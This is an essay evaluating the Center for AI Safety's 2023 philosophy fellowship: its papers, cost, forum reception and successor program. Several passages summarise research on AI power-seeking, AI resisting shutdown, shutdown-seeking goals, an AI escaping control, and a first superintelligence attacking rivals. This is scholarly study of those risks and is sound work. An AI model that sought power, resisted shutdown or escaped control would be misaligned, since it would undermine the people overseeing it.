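Gallow's June 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, has the same five propositions, biases and conclusion as the published paper. The main difference is the title, which changed from a question to an answer.

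The weakest step in Gallow's argument is the one from complete plans to first moves. A plan that begins with gaining power is no more likely than any other single plan. But if most of the plans an AI might favour begin that way, the AI will probably begin that way too, just as it will probably wait on the first day of the prize game. A reader of the draft raised this objection, and Gallow replied that power-seeking plans are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger. His article therefore shows a gap in Bostrom's argument but leaves open whether most AI systems with random goals would start by seeking power.

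Developers also train an AI for particular tasks rather than drawing its goals at random, which presumably makes some goals more likely than others. Gallow mentions this but sets it aside because he wants to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. He ends by calling for empirical research into what future systems will want, if they want anything.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, in the same issue, criticizes the argument on different grounds. Bostrom needs to explain what it is for a means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin argues that the two leading accounts of promotion don't support the version of his thesis that implies danger. Two philosophers whom CAIS had paid to work on AI safety published criticisms of one of the field's main reasons for worry, which suggests that the fellowship left them free to disagree.

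The debate has since continued without the fellows. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler in a later issue of the journal, denies that rational agents must preserve their goals. Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had partly confirmed.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini on what counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this view the Safety Conception.

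Most researchers would probably agree with this if asked, but many talk and act as if a narrower view were true. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two such views. According to the first, the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about disasters that future systems might cause. One of their examples is a 2021 paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues defined the field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", so this was another criticism of Hendrycks in an issue he co-edited.

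On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and projects belong to it because they use engineering methods such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. This would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether AI would seek power, and with them most of the special issue.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions using conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask which concept would be best to have instead of only describing the one people use. Their criteria are that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and should help to reduce harm.

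The Safety Conception does well on the first test, because a philosopher's argument about power-seeking and an engineer's method for spotting unusual inputs have little in common except their aim. On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect which projects get money and which experts governments consult. If AI safety excludes people who study bias, officials seeking advice on AI safety may never hear from them.

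By this definition, research on biased algorithms, surveillance, breaches of privacy and economic harm is AI safety research, just as research on AI-enabled terrorism is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the people who study these harms to work more closely with those who study catastrophes, and they want both groups to have a voice in political discussions. But work on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on using AI to improve people's lives belongs to AI safety only if it also aims to reduce harm.

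The second test depends on a prediction that nobody has checked. A wider label might bring money and attention to research on bias, but it might also let a company claim credit for safety after doing only the easiest parts of it. The definition doesn't settle how to divide a budget. Someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept the whole article and still spend everything on preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask only that funders compare projects on their merits, so they could accept that allocation if the reasons for it were good enough.

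The special issue followed the wider definition. It included an article on bias in machine learning and one by Christian Tarsney. In the abstract on PhilArchive, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people apply to one another.

### Growth outside the special issue

Two of the fellows, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, also published a survey of AI safety, "Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety" (2025), in *Philosophy Compass*, a journal that introduces philosophers to areas outside their own. They identify the research to which philosophers could contribute most, including scalable oversight (supervising AI systems much more capable than their designers) and interpretability (making the workings of complex models understandable).

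CAIS reported at the end of 2023 that the fellows had started two books. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini took on a book about AI welfare for Oxford University Press. They had introduced the subject to other philosophers in a July 2023 post on Daily Nous.

A new journal, *Philosophy of AI*, published its first volume in 2025. Vincent Müller, a guest speaker at the fellowship, founded it with Guido Löhr at a conference in Erlangen in December 2023. Löhr (2025) explains in *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* that no existing journal covered only the philosophy of AI, although universities were creating professorships, research centres and degrees in it.

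The volume opens with an article by Goldstein, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne. They break the argument that AI will cause human extinction into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They call each way a premise could be false a "survival story". In one, people never manage to build such systems. Different stories call for different policies, so someone who expects humanity to survive should be able to name the story they are relying on.

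The journal printed four replies, and the three philosophers answered them. In one reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh called the approach "refreshing" because it starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways humanity could avoid this. Counting these, seven of the eleven articles in the first volume are about existential risk.

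Eric Schwitzgebel searched the Philosopher's Index, a database of philosophy publications, for work on AI in five-year periods from the 1940s to 2021–2025, in an analysis that longform.social reposted. To allow for the database's growth, he divided the number of results by the number of titles and abstracts containing any of nine common words, such as "language", "ethics" and "logic". By this measure, philosophers have recently written more about AI than ever before, after a smaller peak in the late 1980s. The search covered AI in general, so it can't show how much of the new work is about safety, and five-year periods are too long to show whether the rise began before or after the fellowship.

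Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* found that about 1% of job advertisements for philosophers mentioned AI in 2013 and 16% did in 2025. By June 2026 the share had passed 20%, according to Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026), which drew on Lassiter's analysis. Many of these jobs probably involve teaching AI ethics and are unrelated to catastrophic risk, but they give young philosophers a strong reason to publish on AI.

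### How much of the growth came from the fellowship

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains this growth much better than the fellowship does, since a program for twelve people cannot explain a change of this size. Philosophers who had never thought about AI soon saw it used in their students' essays. Daily Nous cited a survey in which 30% of college students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

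Journals were also turning to AI independently of CAIS. *Call for Papers for American Philosophical Quarterly's special issue on The Ethics* (Floridi, 2023) invited articles on AI ethics on 18 January 2023, nine days after the fellows were due to start. The journal later devoted three special issues to the subject, according to the University of Illinois Press.

*Philosophical Studies* already had another collection under way. Lazar (2024) announced in *Normative Theory and AI Special Issue at Philosophical Studies* that eight of the collection's papers were out by March 2024. One had appeared in July 2023, only three weeks after CAIS advertised its own call, so the journal's editors were interested in AI before CAIS approached potential authors. The journal has since published an issue on superintelligent robots, as Philosophy of Computing's *July Edition* (2025) reported, and called for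 papers on AI companions.

Other organisations were paying for similar research. The Future Impact Group has run projects on the foundations of AI safety and on whether AI systems have moral status. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who led one of its projects, also wrote for the special issue. She and the other outside contributors could probably have published their articles elsewhere, but the issue gave them a deadline and placed their work alongside other articles on the same subject.

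Philosophers outside the cohort use the fellows' work. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists a 2023 paper by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, alongside work by Bostrom, as an example of careful work on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Thornley worked at the institute, so this is not entirely independent evidence. The four replies to Goldstein and his co-authors are better evidence because writing a reply takes far more effort than citing a paper, although the journal arranged the exchange.

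CAIS played a large part in one journal issue but only a small part in the wider growth in publishing. How much it added even to that issue depends on what the fellows would otherwise have written. Long was already working on AI sentience and would probably have written about AI welfare anyway. Gallow, by contrast, returned to his old subjects after the seven-month fellowship, so he probably would not have written about instrumental convergence without it.

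## 2023 to 2026: how the program has been judged

Nobody outside CAIS appears to have published an evaluation of the fellowship. CAIS has published totals of what the fellows produced, and forum readers disputed several of the drafts, sometimes harshly. CAIS also had to judge the program, at least implicitly, when deciding whether to run it again.

### CAIS's own totals

On its program page, CAIS credited the fellows with 18 papers "soon to be published". In its December 2023 review, it raised the total to 21 and also listed three workshops at leading philosophy conferences, two books, some op-eds and the special issue. By 2026 it was reporting more than 25 papers and one forthcoming book, with Oxford University Press, but it didn't explain what had happened to the other book.

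The total was bound to rise for a while because philosophy papers take a long time to write and even longer to publish. It's harder to tell what CAIS was counting. The log on its program page lists thirteen papers, nine of them drafts. One is a survey of AI deception by Peter Park, Goldstein and others at CAIS, which the 2023 review lists under CAIS's own research. Another is Harding's article on how language models represent information. Before the fellowship, Harding was already working on that subject and may well have started the article.

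A total also doesn't measure how good the papers are or whether anyone has used them. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked whether the future is likely to contain one dominant superintelligence or several. In their simplest model, the first system ends up alone if it can prepare and carry out an attack in less time than its lead over a rival plus the time the rival needs to set up a defence. If the lead averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lead is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The model is clear, but its answer depends entirely on these times, which nobody knows. An evaluator would want to know whether the model has helped anyone make a decision.

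The totals also don't show what the fellows would have written without the program. Twelve academic philosophers would have written a fair number of papers anyway, some of them about AI. CAIS wrote in 2023 that the fellowship "greatly accelerates" the development of AI safety into an interdisciplinary field, but it has not published an estimate of how many of the papers exist only because of the program.

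### The cost

The $1,433,000 grant from Open Philanthropy is the best public guide to what the fellowship cost. It comes to about $119,000 for each of twelve fellows, or about $68,000 for each of 21 papers. Both figures are rough because the grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (reliability under attack) and for prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the split.

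The advertised stipends and housing money for twelve people would have come to $960,000, not counting meals, travel, student fees and staff. Elsewhere, CAIS budgeted $110,000 for a NeurIPS workshop and $65,000 for a NeurIPS competition. If the other items in the grant cost about that much, roughly $1.26 million was left for the fellowship, or $105,000 per fellow. The fellowship could have cost more, since CAIS may have paid for staff and office space out of other funds.

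The cost per paper is the less useful of the two figures. It falls to about $57,000 if CAIS's later count of 25 papers is right, even though total spending is the same. It also counts the whole grant as the cost of the papers, with none assigned to the workshops, the special issue or the fellows' later careers.

In October 2023, two months after the fellowship ended, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,866,559 for CAIS as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023). The grant was for CAIS as a whole, including its research and advocacy, and was not a judgment on the fellowship. The public description gives no reason for the exit. But the exit may help explain why there was no second cohort, since CAIS was losing the funder that had paid for the first.

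### How readers received the drafts

The first outside comments came before the fellows had written anything. One reader of *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* was sorry that the program excluded undergraduates, master's students and people who were good at philosophy but had never studied it formally. CAIS answered that it would consider an undergraduate with significant research experience. Another reader recommended an existing list of philosophical problems in AI alignment and most wanted someone to solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. None of the papers in CAIS's log seems to be about metaphilosophy.

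Readers were tougher on the fellows' drafts. CAIS posted the drafts on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and described them in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* as "meant to elicit feedback". Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein asked readers to point out related work they had failed to cite. The comments are therefore about unfinished papers, but they are the best evidence of what people already in the field thought of the fellows' work.

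#### Thornley on coherence

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* started a long argument. For about fifteen years, people writing about AI risk had cited theorems that supposedly showed that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. This suggested that very capable AI systems would maximise expected utility, and would therefore be likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

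Thornley looked up the theorems and found that none of them has this consequence. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, has nothing to do with dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern them, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete.

Critics could still appeal to money pumps. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, but prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A. Someone might get it to swap A for B and then B for A−, leaving it worse off. Thornley replied that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−. One reader objected that, after enough choices, an agent following this rule would appear to have complete preferences. This objection is a serious worry for Thornley's later work, which depends on an agent's preferences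 staying incomplete.

Another critic called the title "straightforwardly wrong", because on a looser definition there are plenty of coherence theorems. Thornley answered that those theorems still don't support the conclusion about AI. The critic also thought Thornley was attacking a view that nobody held, that every advanced AI must be a maximiser. Thornley apologised for being unclear and explained that the target was the weaker claim that any agent that isn't a maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation.

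In the most useful comment, a commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously silly. Thornley replied, "Working on it," and a year later published the proposal to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem.

Thornley's draft also appeared on another forum, whose posts are collected on LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page. The draft has 136 comments and a score of 158 there. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known essay on the subject, which Thornley criticised, has the same score and 84 comments. About a dozen later posts link to the draft, including one by Thornley and a review of current research agendas in alignment. People working on the problem clearly read the draft, though the scores don't show who was right.

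#### Goldstein and Robinson on shutdown

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposed giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escaped human control would be more likely to switch itself off than to try to take over. When a draft appeared in May 2023, one forum member dismissed the idea as old and not useful. Goldstein, who knew of a 2015 paper that had briefly considered it, asked for other examples. The critic had none ready and didn't think the idea was worth tracking. Another member remembered a decade of discussion, mostly in comment threads.

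One of Goldstein's co-authors on a different paper called this "an epistemic train wreck". The co-author wrote that a journal referee who suspects an idea is unoriginal has to find the earlier publication. The disagreement arose partly because academics give credit for published work, while forum regulars may regard an idea as old because they have been arguing about it for years.

The same critic's better objection concerned what would count as the AI shutting *itself* down. An AI agent may consist of many runs of one model, along with copies, altered versions and new systems it has built. An AI that wanted only to end itself could leave all of these running. Goldstein suggested that an agent that keeps a record of its experiences could count as shut down when it stops adding to the record. He also expected an AI intelligent enough to build a successor to worry about the successor's goals,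 as people do. The critic answered that the agent could keep its notes somewhere else, and that a desire to end itself gives it no reason to care about its successors' goals.

The critic seems right that the draft needed an account of identity to work. But philosophers have long studied what makes something the same individual over time, so the objection is also a reason to have them work on shutdown. The paper later appeared in the philosophy journal's special issue, though at least one experienced forum reader had considered its idea worthless.

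#### Gallow on instrumental convergence

One reader of Gallow's draft was inclined to accept its conclusion but not its argument. The reader pointed out that an AI would presumably value similar outcomes similarly, whereas Gallow had assumed that the value it gives one outcome is independent of the value it gives any other. This is a good objection, and the published article still makes that assumption. Another reader complained that the models contained nothing like the actions on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove something about every decision the AI might face, rather than about one particular model.

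### Two ways to evaluate a program

On 10 July 2023, while the fellows were still in San Francisco, the Center for AI Safety published three posts in which it tried to measure what field-building programs achieve. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which it defined as a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Other work counts for more or less. In the model for professional programs, one professor counts as ten scientists and one doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist.

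The Center for AI Safety calculated each participant's contribution over a 60-year career as follows:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

The time discount makes research a year from now worth 20% less than research today. The analyst calculates total QARYs with and without the program and takes the difference. Suppose a $100,000 program reaches 100 average researchers and raises the relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Ignoring discounts, each researcher contributes 0.6 QARYs, so the program produces 60, or 600 per million dollars.

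CAIS's estimates for real and hypothetical programs varied enormously:

| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect hidden functions in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
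| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

None of the three posts includes the philosophy fellowship. CAIS designed the models to count only benefits to technical safety research, so they would have left out much of what the fellowship was meant to achieve.

The method could have settled little anyway, because its result depends almost entirely on how much the evaluator thinks philosophy matters to AI safety, which is the point in dispute. In a rough calculation, twelve fellows working 1,200 hours each make 7.2 research years. If CAIS had counted them as average scientists doing work of average relevance, and charged the whole grant to the fellowship, the fellowship would have scored about 5 QARYs per million dollars. The model's hypothetical talented scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With those weights,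 the fellowship would score about 500 before discounting. Neither figure includes the fellows' later careers or subtracts the AI research they would have done anyway.

The published estimates have a similar weakness. CAIS admitted in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* that most assumptions were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". A reader of the post on professional programs saw no reason to believe the figures for how many researchers switch topics after a social event. CAIS replied that it had asked people who had run such events, and that it would prefer to survey participants before and after. Still, the method at least makes the evaluator estimate what would have happened without the program.

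PIBBSS, a research initiative that brings people who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society into AI safety, took a more descriptive approach to reviewing its fellowship. The three-month program ran from June to September 2023, mostly for late-stage doctoral students and postdocs. *Retrospective*, by the organisers Nora and Dusan, describes the 18 fellows and 11 mentors, the staffing (one and a half full-time jobs) and every fellow's project. For one project, it notes that the fellow had submitted no written work.

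They also surveyed the fellows and the mentors. One fellow reported about ten new actual or potential collaborators. One mentor reported learning a theorem that a fellow had proved about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. Most of the mentors were alignment researchers, so their answers help show whether anyone in the field could use the work. CAIS brought in guest speakers from the field for its fellows, but it has published no comparable testimony from those speakers.

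*Retrospective* is also a self-assessment. The organisers chose which anonymous comments to print, and they gave no numbers to support their belief that they had moved more people into AI risk research than in 2022. Their clearest example is an assistant professor of law who moved into AI alignment and wrote a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risk. But readers can see what each fellow did, which a total of 21 or 25 papers doesn't show.

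CAIS could easily have done something similar. It surveyed the users of its compute cluster and the attendees of its three-day law workshop, 91% of whom found the event very useful for meeting collaborators. It doesn't seem to have published a survey of the philosophy fellows, whom it paid for seven months.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has surveyed people about what drew them into AI safety. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the survey took place in 2023 and mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. The fellows arrived after that period, so the survey can't measure the fellowship's influence.

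### What CAIS did next

CAIS has called the fellowship a success but has not repeated it, despite Zhang's early hopes. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, remarked in *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) that CAIS used to have some philosophers working for it but "it's not clear that's still the case". It made this comment in passing, and the only philosopher it named there was Long, a former fellow.

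CAIS did launch a program for other disciplines. In March 2026, it posted a notice, *AI and Society Fellowship*, inviting scholars in economics, law, international relations and neighbouring fields to San Francisco from 1 June to 21 August. CAIS said the program built on the success of the 2023 fellowship, which it described as similar in size.

CAIS said it chose these disciplines because it wanted to know who benefits from AI, who bears the risks, how governments should respond and how AI may change the balance of power between countries. It expected some of the most important ideas to come from people trained to think about markets, legal institutions and international politics, but it did not say that philosophers had disappointed it.

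The new fellowship was also shorter, lasting under three months instead of seven, and it paid $25,000, out of which fellows had to cover their own housing. Applicants still needed no experience of AI research, but CAIS asked for a project proposal and preferred people who had already thought about how AI affects their discipline. It wanted early results within three to six months and would accept a blog post or a lecture series instead of a journal article. Most of the philosophers' articles for the special issue, by contrast, appeared in print two years after their fellowship.

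These changes suggest that CAIS still wanted to bring academics to San Francisco to work on AI, but at lower cost and in less time. Money may have been the main reason, or CAIS may have decided that AI was moving too quickly for academic publishing. The AI and Society fellows finished in August 2026, and CAIS does not appear to have published their names or results yet.
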